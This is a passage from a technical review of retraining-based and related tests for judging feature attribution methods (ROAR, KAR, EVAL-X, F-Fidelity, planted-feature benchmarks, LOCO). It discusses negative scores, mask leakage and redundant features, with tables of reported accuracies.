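| Random choice | 37.24 | 38.12 | 68.13 | 68.37 |
| Gradient | 57.51 | 56.08 | 78.82 | 78.36 |
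| Integrated gradients | 62.64 | 60.30 | 82.35 | 80.87 |
| SmoothGrad (on gradients) | 64.64 | 65.02 | 83.30 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (on gradients) | 55.32 | 12.40 | 73.05 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad (on gradients) | 55.03 | 9.23 | 74.24 | 15.69 |

KAR separated the methods from random selection better than the phrase "poor discriminator" implies. On Birdsnap, every method beat random selection by at least 10 points, including gradients and integrated gradients, which did worse than random selection under ROAR. KAR and ROAR also gave conflicting results about which methods were good. On ImageNet, VarGrad applied to gradients had the best ROAR result at the highest removal level, but keeping its top 10% of pixels gave 53.38% accuracy, about ten points below random selection.

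On Birdsnap, a new network reached about 65% accuracy when trained with only the tenth of pixels that SmoothGrad scored highest, and about the same with only the lowest-scored tenth. Accuracy was 66.65% on intact images and about 38% with a random tenth, so the lowest-scored pixels were not the least informative. SmoothGrad scores can be negative, which puts pixels with large negative scores at the bottom of the ranking and those with scores near zero in the middle. Mask leakage may also have contributed to the accuracy at both ends.

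### Why negative scores matter

A negative score means that the attribution method treats a feature as evidence against the class, but the feature may still matter a great deal to the model. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking the pixels, so that only magnitude affected the ranking, the three basic methods went from worse than random to slightly better than random under ROAR. They suggested that negative signals may be just as important to a prediction as positive ones.

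Cai and colleagues treat this problem as part of a broader one. They argue that ROAR assumes the original model uses all the task-relevant information in its input, since only then would removing the features that matter to the model leave nothing for a new model to learn from. Training does not guarantee that the model uses all this information, because it may learn too little from the data or ignore features that duplicate others. Information can also survive in features with negative scores, even when the model uses those features.

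Their analysis concerns evidence that two classes share. Suppose a collection has ten equally common digits, and a vertical stroke appears in every 1 and in 80% of the 7s. The stroke is better evidence for a 1 than for a 7, so it may get a negative score in an image of a 7, where the horizontal bar is the main evidence. ROAR removes the stroke from the 1s, where its score is high, but leaves it in the 7s. The stroke then appears only in 7s, and a new network trained on the altered data can learn to treat it as a sign of a 7. The mutual information between the stroke and whether the digit is a 7 rises from about 0.16 to 0.33 bits.

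Cai and colleagues present the general result as a theorem, but their proof uses an approximation that can fail. The information does rise whenever the shared feature is at least as common in the class as in the other images taken together, as in the example, but otherwise it can fall. Suppose there are three equally common classes, and a feature appears in every image of the first, a tenth of the images of the second and none of the third. Removing the feature from the first class lowers its information about the second class from about 0.13 to 0.05 bits.

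The theorem also concerns only one feature, and does not mean that removal adds label information to the whole image. The stroke becomes a clear sign of a 7 because the mask differs between 1s and 7s, so this effect overlaps with mask leakage.

The same mechanism can inflate a KAR score. KAR keeps the stroke in the 1s and removes it from the 7s, where its score is negative. The stroke now appears only in 1s, and its information about whether the digit is a 1 rises from 0.29 to 0.47 bits, the maximum possible. Class-dependent removal thus lowers a method's standing under ROAR and raises it under KAR, so it may explain both results when a method does badly in the first test and well in the second.

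### Supporting a class but getting a negative score

Cai and colleagues show that even a correct attribution method must sometimes give negative scores to parts of the object it is explaining. The reason is the softmax function, which most classifiers use to convert raw class scores into probabilities. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each raw score, then divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

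Suppose a classifier has three classes, and without a certain feature each has a raw score of 0 and a probability of one third. The feature adds 1 to the raw score of class 7 and 2 to that of class 1. The probability of class 7 becomes

e / (e + e² + 1) = 2.72 / 11.11, or about 24%.

The feature raises the raw score of class 7, but it raises the score of class 1 more, so the probability of class 7 falls. A correct attribution for that probability is therefore negative.

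Cai and colleagues call such a feature a weak positive contributor. If ξ is the feature's contribution to a class's raw score, the condition is that e^ξ for the class being explained is greater than 1 but less than the average of e^ξ over the other classes, weighted by their probabilities when the feature is absent. An experimenter can avoid this case by explaining the raw score instead of the probability, but a feature's contribution to a raw score can also be negative.

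### Ranking by magnitude or keeping features

One remedy is to remove features in order of the absolute value of their scores. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with integrated gradients, removing 90% of features. Retrained accuracy was 6% below that for random removal, so integrated gradients passed a test that it fails when features are ranked by signed scores.

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), which tests explanations of a classifier for cases at the European Court of Human Rights, runs ROAR with both rankings and predicts that ranking by magnitude will be more reliable when scores can be negative. Hama and colleagues also used both rankings and got almost straight error curves each time, so negative scores alone do not explain their ROAR results.

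Redundancy still affects the test when features are removed by the magnitude of their scores, so Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-scored features. They think ROAR tests whether a method identifies all the task-relevant features, while KAR tests whether it identifies the features that influence the model's decisions.

### Results with full retraining

Cai and colleagues tested gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on the image collections MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL10. STL10 images are larger than CIFAR-10 images. They used a different network for each collection, replaced 90% of the pixels and averaged the results of five training runs. The table shows accuracy after retraining, in per cent.

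| Test and data | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR, MNIST | 78.62 | 88.93 | 89.30 | 97.02 |
| ROAR, CIFAR-10 | 63.34 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 79.54 |
| ROAR, STL10 | 60.19 | 62.16 | 65.85 | 60.66 |
| KAR, MNIST | 78.62 | 94.38 | 97.34 | 98.99 |
| KAR, CIFAR-10 | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |
| KAR, STL10 | 60.19 | 60.42 | 62.71 | 71.99 |

Under ROAR, every method did worse than random removal, although the gap for integrated gradients on STL10 was within the variation between runs. Under KAR, integrated gradients had the highest accuracy on all three datasets, but its lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 was only 0.41 points, less than the standard deviation of either result.

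Cai and colleagues suggest in their discussion of limitations that the two tests be read together. If a method is effective, a model retrained on the pixels it scores highest should be more accurate than one retrained on the pixels it scores lowest. Integrated gradients met this condition on all three datasets. Gradients and SmoothGrad failed it on CIFAR-10 and STL10, though some of the differences are small.

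The MNIST results may have a simpler explanation. MNIST images show white digits on a black background. If integrated gradients uses a black reference image, every black pixel matches it and gets a score of zero. The pixels at both ends of the ranking then come mainly from the digit, while a random tenth of the pixels is mostly background. This could explain why keeping the pixels at either end gave at least 97% accuracy, compared with 79% for random selection. A mask that kept the brightest pixels, without using the model, would be a more informative control.

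### Why the 2019 results looked different

In the appendix to the extended version of their paper, Cai and colleagues dispute the claim that KAR is poor at separating good methods from bad ones. They point out that Hooker and colleagues compared methods with signed scores to methods, such as VarGrad, whose scores are never negative. ROAR automatically ranks the unsigned scores by magnitude, so they avoid the distortion that negative scores cause. The comparison therefore exaggerated how well ROAR separates methods and made KAR look weak by comparison.

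The 2019 figures partly support this explanation. Among the three basic methods, which all have signed scores, the range of accuracies with a tenth of the pixels left is about the same in both tests:

| Range in percentage points | ROAR | KAR |
|---|---|---|
| Birdsnap | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Food 101 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| ImageNet | 3.6 | 3.4 |

However, ignoring signs can't explain most of ROAR's overall range, because squaring alone had a much smaller effect than SmoothGrad-Squared. Compact masks may account for part of the remaining difference.

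### Fine-tuning only the classification head

Cai and colleagues also wanted to reduce the cost of retraining and keep more of the original model. An image classifier's hidden layers convert the image into a list of numbers, and its last layer, the classification head, combines these numbers into class scores. In the test they call KAFT-C (keep and fine-tune the classification head), they proceed as follows:

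1. Take the original network and a tenth of the training images.
2. Keep the highest-scored pixels in each image and replace the rest.
3. Freeze the hidden layers and train only the head on the altered images, for about a tenth of the usual number of passes through the data.
4. Measure accuracy on altered test images.

They estimate that this is 100 times faster than KAR. The removal counterpart, |RAFT-C|, removes the pixels with the largest absolute scores and then trains the head in the same way. A good method should keep accuracy high in KAFT-C and lower it in |RAFT-C|. The summary score, ΔAcc, is the area between the two accuracy curves, which equals the average gap in percentage points over ten removal levels from 0% to 90%. A larger ΔAcc is better.

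| Network and data | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Expected gradients | Smoothed integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 26.01 | 39.48 | | 72.48 | | |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.44 | 5.24 | | 20.03 | | |
| EfficientNet, STL10 | −0.41 | 0.92 | | 21.67 | | |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.84 | 9.58 | 13.04 | 21.50 | 20.73 | 30.07 |
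| SwinT, ImageNet | −5.02 | 14.43 | 2.14 | 3.31 | 15.59 | 30.05 |

The ImageNet experiments added three methods. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many reference images. Smoothed integrated gradients adds noise to the points along the path from the reference to the image.

Integrated gradients did best on the three smaller collections and did well on ResNet-50, but it did poorly on SwinT, a transformer network, where its curves were close to those for random removal in both tests. One possible reason, according to Cai and colleagues, is that the path from the reference image may cross a long stretch where the network's output barely changes, so the average gradient mostly reflects that stretch. The similar score for gradient × input, which takes a gradient at only one point, fits this explanation.

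The other possibility is that interacting features cancel out. For the function (x1 − x2)², the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes only through points where x1 equals x2 and both gradients are zero. Integrated gradients therefore gives both features a score of zero, although changing either alone would change the output. Adding noise moves the points off this path, which may be why the smoothed version scored about 30 on both ImageNet networks.

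The MNIST score also includes an artefact. With 90% of pixels removed by magnitude, |RAFT-C| gave 11.35% accuracy for integrated gradients, with no variation between runs. A network would get the same score if it predicted "1" for every image, because 11.35% of the MNIST test images show the digit 1. The removal had probably erased the digits completely, as it would have with any method that ranked the digit above the background.

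Freezing the hidden layers brings back some of the distribution shift that retraining was meant to remove. When Cai and colleagues removed a random tenth of the pixels from ImageNet images, the accuracy of ResNet-50 with a retrained head fell from 76.13% to 60.92%. Hooker and colleagues had found a fall of only about four points with full retraining. So most of the 15-point fall probably comes from hidden layers that handle altered images badly rather than from lost information.

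KAFT-C has its own problem with negative scores because it first removes the pixels with the most negative scores, which may matter a great deal to the model. On ResNet-50, removing the lowest-scored tenth of pixels left accuracy at 53.80% for gradients and 50.53% for SmoothGrad, both well below the 60.92% for random removal. Yet both methods had positive ΔAcc scores, because ΔAcc compares the two removal orders with each other, not with random removal.

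### Does KAR come closer to the original model?

Cai and colleagues judge the new tests partly by whether they rank methods as theory predicts. They expect integrated gradients to beat SmoothGrad because it uses a reference image to represent missing features, and SmoothGrad to beat plain gradients because it reduces noise. KAR and its variants reproduce this order, which they take as support for those tests, while ROAR contradicts it, which they take as a sign of distortion in ROAR. But nobody knows which method best describes these networks, and the tests are supposed to help answer that question.

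The reference image may also give integrated gradients an advantage, because the experiments take their fill values from it. Cai and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that an attribution only makes sense relative to its reference. That is reasonable for explaining what a score means, but it makes it less surprising that the method and the test agree.

The results do not always follow the predicted order. In the 2019 study, KAR ranked SmoothGrad applied to gradients above integrated gradients on both Birdsnap and Food 101 when a tenth of the pixels remained. SmoothGrad also scored far above integrated gradients on SwinT, where Cai and colleagues blamed the attribution method rather than the test. They may be right, and measuring the gradients along the path could check their explanation. But the predicted order can't validate a test if results that contradict it are never counted against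 the test.

A dataset whose informative features are known offers a better check. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and an uninformative pattern in the other, placing the digit at the top or bottom at random. Blanking out the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged, which confirmed that the networks relied on the digit. Yet gradient maps from ordinary networks highlighted both halves. This agreed with their retraining results on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet. On both, when they kept less than 40% of the pixels, networks retrained on the pixels with the largest gradients were less accurate than networks retrained on those with the smallest.

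In that dataset, only the digit contains information about the label, so an accurate network must rely on it. KAR can give a high score to a wrong explanation when the data contains a second predictive feature that the network ignores. In the earlier study of simplicity bias, for example, networks relied only on a digit and ignored the photograph of a car or truck beside it. An attribution that highlighted only the photograph would be completely wrong, but it would get a high KAR score because a new network can learn to classify the photographs accurately.

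Training only the head would catch this error if the hidden layers had discarded the information in the photograph. Cai and colleagues argue similarly that freezing these layers reduces the effect of redundancy. However, hidden layers can contain information that the original head ignores. Deep feature reweighting relies on this possibility to make classifiers less dependent on misleading clues. It retrains only the last layer, on the assumption that the hidden layers have already learned the relevant features well enough. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the technique on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve accuracy for the groups on which a model does worst, though it remains susceptible to misleading correlations. If a network's hidden layers kept information about the photograph, a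 new head could learn to use it, and the wrong attribution would also pass KAFT-C.

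## Tests that keep the original model

Any retraining, even of the last layer alone, can teach a network to use information that the original network ignored. The deletion test avoids this by leaving the model unchanged, but deleting features causes distribution shift. Researchers have tried to solve this problem by preparing models for missing inputs, or by training one extra model to evaluate every explanation. Others plant a feature in the data that they know an accurate model must use.

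### Counterfactual Training

Hase and colleagues prepare a model while it is learning its task, so that hidden features are familiar by the time anyone explains it. They call this Counterfactual Training and apply it to text classifiers:

1. Take a batch of training texts with their labels.
2. For each text, pick a share of tokens to keep (5%, 10%, 20% or 50%) and choose the tokens at random.
3. Add a copy of each text to the batch with the other tokens hidden. The copy keeps the original label.
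4. Train the model on the doubled batch.
5. After training, apply the attribution method to this model, hide tokens according to the scores, and record how the same model's output changes.

The training masks do not depend on the model, so the model cannot learn to recognise a class from the shape of an explanation. One training run is enough to test every attribution method. The test can also evaluate the explanation of a single prediction, which ROAR cannot do.

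The table shows the accuracy on intact texts, in per cent.

| Dataset | Standard training | Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 85.84 | 85.08 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 74.16 | 73.76 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 89.66 | 89.72 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 58.81 | 57.35 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.89 | 92.43 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 68.96 | 67.76 |

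Counterfactual Training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points, though five of the six differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the individual figures. It also made the models much more robust to missing words. When the researchers hid random tokens, it reduced the loss of accuracy by up to 22.9 points.

It also changed the scores of explanations. Hase and colleagues measured how far a model's confidence in its prediction fell when they hid the tokens that an explanation marked as important. For explanations from LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one input, the fall was smaller in the prepared models on all six datasets, for example 36 points instead of 52 on BoolQ and 22 instead of 34 on FEVER. They attribute the difference to distribution shift, since it is easier to find tokens whose removal pushes an unprepared model's confidence to 0 or 1.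 But a prepared model may also have learned to use other words, such as "liked" in the earlier film review when "great" is hidden. Both effects make the fall smaller, and we can't tell from these results how much each contributed.

Some distribution shift probably remains, because random masks hide different tokens than an attribution method would. Training on real explanations would match the test exactly, but it could require up to 1,000 times as many passes through the model, and the explanations would keep changing as the model learned. Hase and colleagues tried using real explanations only in the last round of training. The resulting models sometimes scored much like unprepared ones, which suggested they were less robust to hidden tokens.

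*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) applies a similar method to the language model RoBERTa. The paper reports no loss of performance on any of sixteen datasets and uses a statistical test to check that masked texts have become familiar to the model. For images, *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) proposes the in-domain single-deletion score. The training procedure deletes patches from half of the images so that both intact and incomplete images become familiar to the model. The choice of patches doesn't depend on any attribution method, so researchers can compare many methods on a single model.

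All of these tests evaluate explanations of the prepared model. If an organisation uses that model, the results apply to the model that makes its decisions. An organisation that already uses an unprepared model has to replace it or accept that the results describe a different model.

### EVAL-X

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, train EVAL-X, the separate evaluator mentioned earlier, to predict the label from any subset of the features. During training, they hide each feature with probability one half, regardless of the input. To test an explanation, they give EVAL-X only the features it selects and measure EVAL-X's accuracy. High accuracy counts in favour of the explanation, as in KAR.

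Jethani and colleagues wanted to detect an extreme form of mask leakage. The explanation methods L2X and INVASE each train two networks together, one to select pixels from an image and the other to predict the class from those pixels. The first network can recognise the class itself and encode it in its choice of pixels. The table shows percentage accuracies on handwritten digits.

| Explanation method | Its own predictor | EVAL-X |
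|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X selected one pixel per image. Its predictor had learned which positions stood for which digits, but EVAL-X had not, and EVAL-X's 11.4% accuracy is about what it would get by predicting "1" every time. REAL-X is the researchers' own method, and its predictor, like EVAL-X, is trained on random masks, so its success under EVAL-X is partly a result of its design.

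EVAL-X prevents the evaluator from learning a code in the masks, but it still measures the information left in the data. Jethani and colleagues validated EVAL-X by comparing it with separate models, each trained on one subset of the features, and used their results as the ground truth. In effect, EVAL-X approximates many KAR experiments with one training run. This supports Hase and colleagues' objection that EVAL-X's scores may not reflect the model that performs the task.

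### F-Fidelity and its comparison with ROAR

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, start from a copy of the original model, which seems a better way to preserve its behaviour. With their default settings, the test works as follows:

1. Continue training the copy on inputs with up to 10% of their features removed at random, using the true labels.
2. Take the features that an explanation scores highest, and remove a random half of them, but never more than 10% of the whole input.
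3. Check whether the copy still predicts the right label. Repeat the random removal 50 times and average the results.
4. Subtract this average from the copy's accuracy on intact inputs. A larger fall counts as a better explanation.

The 10% limit keeps the test inputs similar to those in step 1. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, blanking out a random 10% of the pixels lowered the original ResNet's accuracy from 73.23% to 41.81%, while the copy with the extra training still reached 72.97%.

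Zheng and colleagues compared F-Fidelity with ROAR. They took an explanation they considered good and made worse versions by adding increasing amounts of random noise. A reliable test should rank the versions from least to most noisy. In the table, 1 means the test recovered this order exactly when it removed the important pixels, and −1 means it reversed the order. Like F-Fidelity, the earlier R-Fidelity test removes a random part of the highest-scored features, but it scores the original model without extra training.

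| Data and starting explanation | Deletion test | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, LayerCAM | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

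F-Fidelity did at least as well as the other tests in every row. In two rows, ROAR ranked the explanations almost exactly backwards, with the noisiest first. Zheng and colleagues suggest mask leakage and training problems as possible causes. Leakage is plausible because Grad-CAM and LayerCAM, a related method, highlight compact areas whose outline may reveal the class, and noise breaks up the outline. But the deletion test made nearly the same mistake on CIFAR-100, and its network could not have learned from the masks. Scattered holes may disturb a network more than compact ones do when it hasn't been trained on images with holes.

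R-Fidelity matched F-Fidelity in three of the five rows, so much of the improvement over the deletion test came from removing fewer features at random. R-Fidelity keeps the original model, which matters for measuring reliance. F-Fidelity's extra training helped only with Grad-CAM and LayerCAM on CIFAR-100.

The comparison is also limited evidence that a test measures reliance. Adding noise to a good explanation makes it a worse account of the model and a worse guide to where the label information is, so a test could rank the versions correctly by measuring either. To separate the two, the researchers would need an explanation that is right about the data but wrong about the model.

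The theory behind F-Fidelity suggests that its score measures information left in the data. The F-Fidelity paper proves that, under certain conditions, the score rises as an explanation grows to include all the most influential features and later falls as it adds weaker ones, so the pattern of scores shows how many influential features there are. The proof assumes that the copy's accuracy on a masked input equals the probability of the label given what remains visible, which is a measure of the remaining information.

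How closely the copy resembles the original depends on the extra training. Zheng and colleagues found that removing more features during training made the copy more robust but made its predictions agree less with the original model's. They consider 10% a reasonable compromise, and they show that Grad-CAM maps for the two networks look similar. However, the ResNet copy trained for 100 passes through the data, as many as the original, so it could have changed a lot.

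F-Fidelity takes less time than ROAR to compare several attribution methods. Evaluating two methods on Tiny ImageNet took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 with ROAR. Each further method would add roughly 550 seconds with F-Fidelity and 3,700 with ROAR, because only ROAR needs a new training run for each method.

Zheng and colleagues also recommend measuring the original model's accuracy after removing a random 5% or 10% of the features, which can show that the copy is unnecessary. On film reviews, blanking out 10% of the tokens lowered the accuracy of one of their networks only from 82.45% to 79.82%. The ordinary deletion test ranked the noisy explanations almost perfectly for this network, so Zheng and colleagues prefer this simpler test in such cases.

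### Which tests can tell two identical features apart?

Suppose again that features A and B both always equal the label, and that the original model outputs A and ignores B. Training now hides each feature with probability one half by setting it to 0. The rule "output A" is always right when the label is 0 but only half the time when the label is 1, so its accuracy is 75%. The rule "output 1 if either A or B is 1" fails only when the label is 1 and both features are hidden, so its accuracy is 87.5%. Training on random masks rewards a model for using both features, whichever one it would otherwise have used.

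The table shows the accuracy of each test's model after the experimenter removes A, assuming that training finds the better rule.

| Model that the test scores | Original model reads A | Original model reads B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model (deletion test) | 50 | 100 |
| Model prepared by Counterfactual Training | 100 | 100 |
| Separate evaluator (EVAL-X) | 100 | 100 |
| Retrained copy (F-Fidelity) | 100 | 100 |

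The deletion test shows which feature the original model uses, and R-Fidelity would too. If an explanation selects A and one irrelevant feature, R-Fidelity removes each of them half the time, so the average accuracy is 75% for the model that uses A and 100% for the model that uses B.

The result for Counterfactual Training is correct for the prepared model, which can do without either feature if it has the other. It doesn't show which features the model would have used if it hadn't been trained on masked copies. F-Fidelity's milder masking may preserve more of the original behaviour. If there are twenty features and the procedure removes two at random, "output A" is still 95% accurate, compared with 99.7% for the rule that uses both, so the copy can still gain accuracy by learning to use both, but less than it could under heavier masking.

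Hase and colleagues consider the objection that a masked text may no longer deserve its label, because the hidden words may have been decisive. They answer that the best model will base its prediction on the evidence still visible. So in general, the better the preparation works, the closer a deletion test on the prepared model comes to measuring remaining information, because training has taught the model to rely on whatever is left.

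When A and B are exact copies, no test that uses only familiar inputs can tell the two original models apart. The experimenter needs an input where A and B differ or one is missing, and the ordinary data contain no such input. Training on masked inputs makes those inputs familiar, but it also teaches the model how to respond to them.

Jethani and colleagues describe a framework in which the evaluator can learn a trained model's outputs instead of the true labels. With exact copies this changes nothing, because the outputs equal the labels, but with partial copies it can make a difference. Suppose A and B each agree with the label 90% of the time and make independent errors. An evaluator trained on the labels is 90% accurate with either feature alone. An evaluator trained on the outputs of the model that reads A predicts those outputs perfectly from A but only 82% of the time from B. Comparing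 the two scores therefore shows which feature matches the model better, although the high score for B still comes from the correlation in the data.

Redundant features also cause problems for the deletion test. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that outputs 1 when either of two features is 1. If both are 1, removing only the first leaves the output unchanged, so that feature looks useless. The experimenter has to test features together as well as separately to discover that the model uses both.

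### Planting a feature

Zhou and colleagues avoid having to infer what a model uses by altering the data before training. Their running example is a set of X-ray images labelled for cancer:

1. Keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original content of the images can now have an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5, the limit is 50%.
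2. Add a local change that depends on the new label, such as a watermark on every positive image.
3. Train a model on the altered data. If its accuracy is reliably above the limit, it must be using the planted change.
4. Add up the absolute attribution scores inside the altered region and divide by the total for the whole image. When r = 0.5 and the model is almost perfectly accurate, this share should be close to 100%.

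In step 3, a model that doesn't use the planted change has an expected accuracy of at most 50%, so its chance of reaching 95% on 200 test images by luck is below 10⁻⁴³.

The region in step 4 must include every place where a change could have appeared. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have it at the bottom, a model can classify every image using only the top. The absence of a watermark there is then evidence for the negative class, so an attribution method that highlights the empty space is correct.

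Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, with random labels and one of five planted changes (blurring, brightness, hue, pixel noise or a watermark). They tested gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on the networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, about 70% of the total. No method consistently placed nearly all its attribution in the altered region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from a random map.

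Zhou and colleagues also show how redundancy can spoil a planted test. In an earlier study, researchers had put dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the label perfectly and assumed that an accurate network must rely on the background. When Zhou and colleagues trained networks on those images, they got high accuracy from the background alone, from the animals alone and from both, so high accuracy couldn't show which of them a network used. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) trained models to have a known order of feature importance. Zhou and colleagues make a similar criticism of this work, that a network can ignore an object that also predicts the label if the background is enough to classify the image.

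Randomising the labels solves this problem because the original content no longer predicts them. But it does so by removing the redundancy, so the test doesn't show how an attribution method behaves when a network ignores a useful copy. An experimenter could test that by training a model on data where A is informative and B is random, then explaining its predictions on examples where B equals A. If changing B doesn't change the model's output, a faithful method should give B no credit.

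*AttributionLab* (2023) gains more control by using synthetic networks as well as synthetic data. An experimenter can build a network whose output depends on A but not B, and so knows the correct attribution without inferring it from accuracy. *AttributionLab* acknowledges that its examples may look primitive beside real data and networks trained on it. Planted tests in general evaluate an attribution method on models made for the purpose, so a method that finds a watermark in a bird photograph may still miss a subtle pattern in a medical image.

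Zhou and colleagues describe a more direct check for a model already in use, when someone suspects it relies on a particular feature. If a hospital's images contain a timestamp, the experimenter can compare the model's predictions on the same image with and without it. This comparison needs no retraining or attribution method, and it can also tell the two identical features apart. But the experimenter has to know which feature to change, and people often use attribution methods because they cannot list every misleading feature in advance.

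## Conclusions that retraining tests can support

Many people remove features and retrain to learn something about the data, such as whether a hospital can stop ordering a blood test, or whether half of each input is enough to predict the label. Retraining is the right test for these questions because they concern what a model could learn rather than what a particular model has learned.

### Three questions about a feature

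Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, give the example of a doctor who has measured several biomarkers and wants to know how they relate to a disease. The doctor could ask three things, and retraining can answer each:

- Is a biomarker associated with the disease at all? Train a model on that biomarker alone and check whether it beats the best constant guess.
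- Does the biomarker improve predictions for someone who already has all the others? Train one model with it and one without it.
- Could a few chosen biomarkers replace it? Train on those few, with and without the biomarker in question.

The comparison with all the other features available is leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO), which Lei and colleagues introduced in 2018. For feature j it is

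LOCO_j = E[L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))].

Here L is the penalty for a wrong prediction, f is a model trained on all the features, and f₋ⱼ is a new model trained the same way without feature j.

The answers to the doctor's questions can differ. Suppose the label is 1 exactly when two coin tosses come out differently. Either toss alone doesn't help predict the label, but removing one leaves a model guessing. By contrast, a noisy copy of a feature that fully determines the outcome predicts well alone but adds nothing to the original feature.

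Ewald and colleagues prove that if both models are the best possible under squared error or cross-entropy (a logarithmic penalty on predicted probabilities), a nonzero LOCO means that the feature contains information about the outcome that the others lack. A LOCO of zero rules this out only under cross-entropy. Under squared error, for example, a feature that affects how widely the outcome varies but not its average has a LOCO of zero, because using it doesn't reduce the error. They add that in practice nobody can be certain of having the best possible model.

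Their simulation also shows how far LOCO can differ from reliance. The outcome is

Y = X4 + X5 + X4·X5 + noise,

where X5 is independent of the other features, and X4 equals another feature, X3, plus a small error with a standard deviation of 0.1. By this formula, shuffling either X4 or X5 raises the squared error of a correct model by about 4, so the model relies on them equally. Dropping X5 and retraining raises the error by about 2, but dropping X4 raises it by only 0.02, because X3 can replace it. Ewald and colleagues say that only X5 adds anything to the other features, which is true except for this 0.02.

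One of the fitted models also contained the term 0.36·X1 − 0.36·X2, where X1 and X2 are near-copies of each other and unrelated to the outcome Y. The two parts normally cancel. Shuffling X1 stops them from cancelling and makes the predictions worse, so the model relies on X1 even though X1 is useless for predicting Y.

### The case for refitting

In *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019; journal version with Zhou, 2021), Hooker and Mentch argue that shuffling is misleading when features depend on each other, and they recommend retraining as one alternative. (This is Giles Hooker, not the Hooker who introduced ROAR.) Shuffling one of two correlated features creates combinations that the training data does not contain. In their example, a model that takes sex and pregnancy as inputs would have to make predictions for pregnant men.

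One simulation used data from a linear formula with ten features, two of which, x1 and x2, had a correlation of 0.9. In both random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and neural networks, x1 and x2 ranked above three independent features with the same coefficients, and often above a feature with a coefficient 20% larger. In linear models fitted to the same data, the features ranked in the correct order.

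A simpler simulation shows why this error occurs. The outcome depends on x1 alone, and x2 is correlated with x1. Shuffling x2 produces points with a high x1 and a low x2, where there is almost no training data. For such a point, each tree in the forest predicts the average outcome of the training points in the leaf it reaches, and these can have a very different x1. The prediction therefore changes a lot when x2 changes, which makes x2 look important.

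When Hooker and Mentch instead trained a new model after dropping or shuffling a feature, the ranking no longer exaggerated the importance of x1 and x2. These measures are also biased, because they make each correlated feature look less important than its coefficient implies. Hooker and Mentch call this compensation, and say the most reliable way they know to detect it is to remove pairs of features together and retrain.

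The choice of method also matters with real data. They used random forests to predict hourly bike rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important when they shuffled it in the original forest, but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and trained a new one. Someone using the original forest to select features might have kept temperature rather than the year, and they suggest this choice could harm later analysis.

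This argument for retraining is strong for questions about the data but weaker for questions about the forest, whose output does change with x2 on unusual inputs. Someone who expects to use the forest on such inputs needs to know about this dependence.

Conditional permutation is a compromise that keeps the original model but replaces a feature's values only with ones that are likely given the other features. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a conditional version of model reliance, which the 2018 paper measured by swapping values freely. But if A and B are exact copies, the only plausible value of A is the one it already has. Conditional permutation then changes nothing and gives both features a score of zero, even for a model that uses only A.

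### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) name the two aims these methods serve. They study SHAP, which has to estimate what a model would predict if some features were unknown. The interventional version fills in the unknown features with values from the dataset, regardless of the known features, while the observational version uses only values that fit the known features.

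In one study, a linear model was trained on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit. Observational SHAP gave it some, because it is correlated with features the model used.

Chen and colleagues argue that either answer can be right. In one test, they explained a model that predicts whether borrowers will default, then set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was almost inevitable because, for a linear model, the interventional score is exactly how much the output changes when a feature is set to its average. The interventional ranking is still useful to a rejected applicant, who wants to know what would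 change this model's output.

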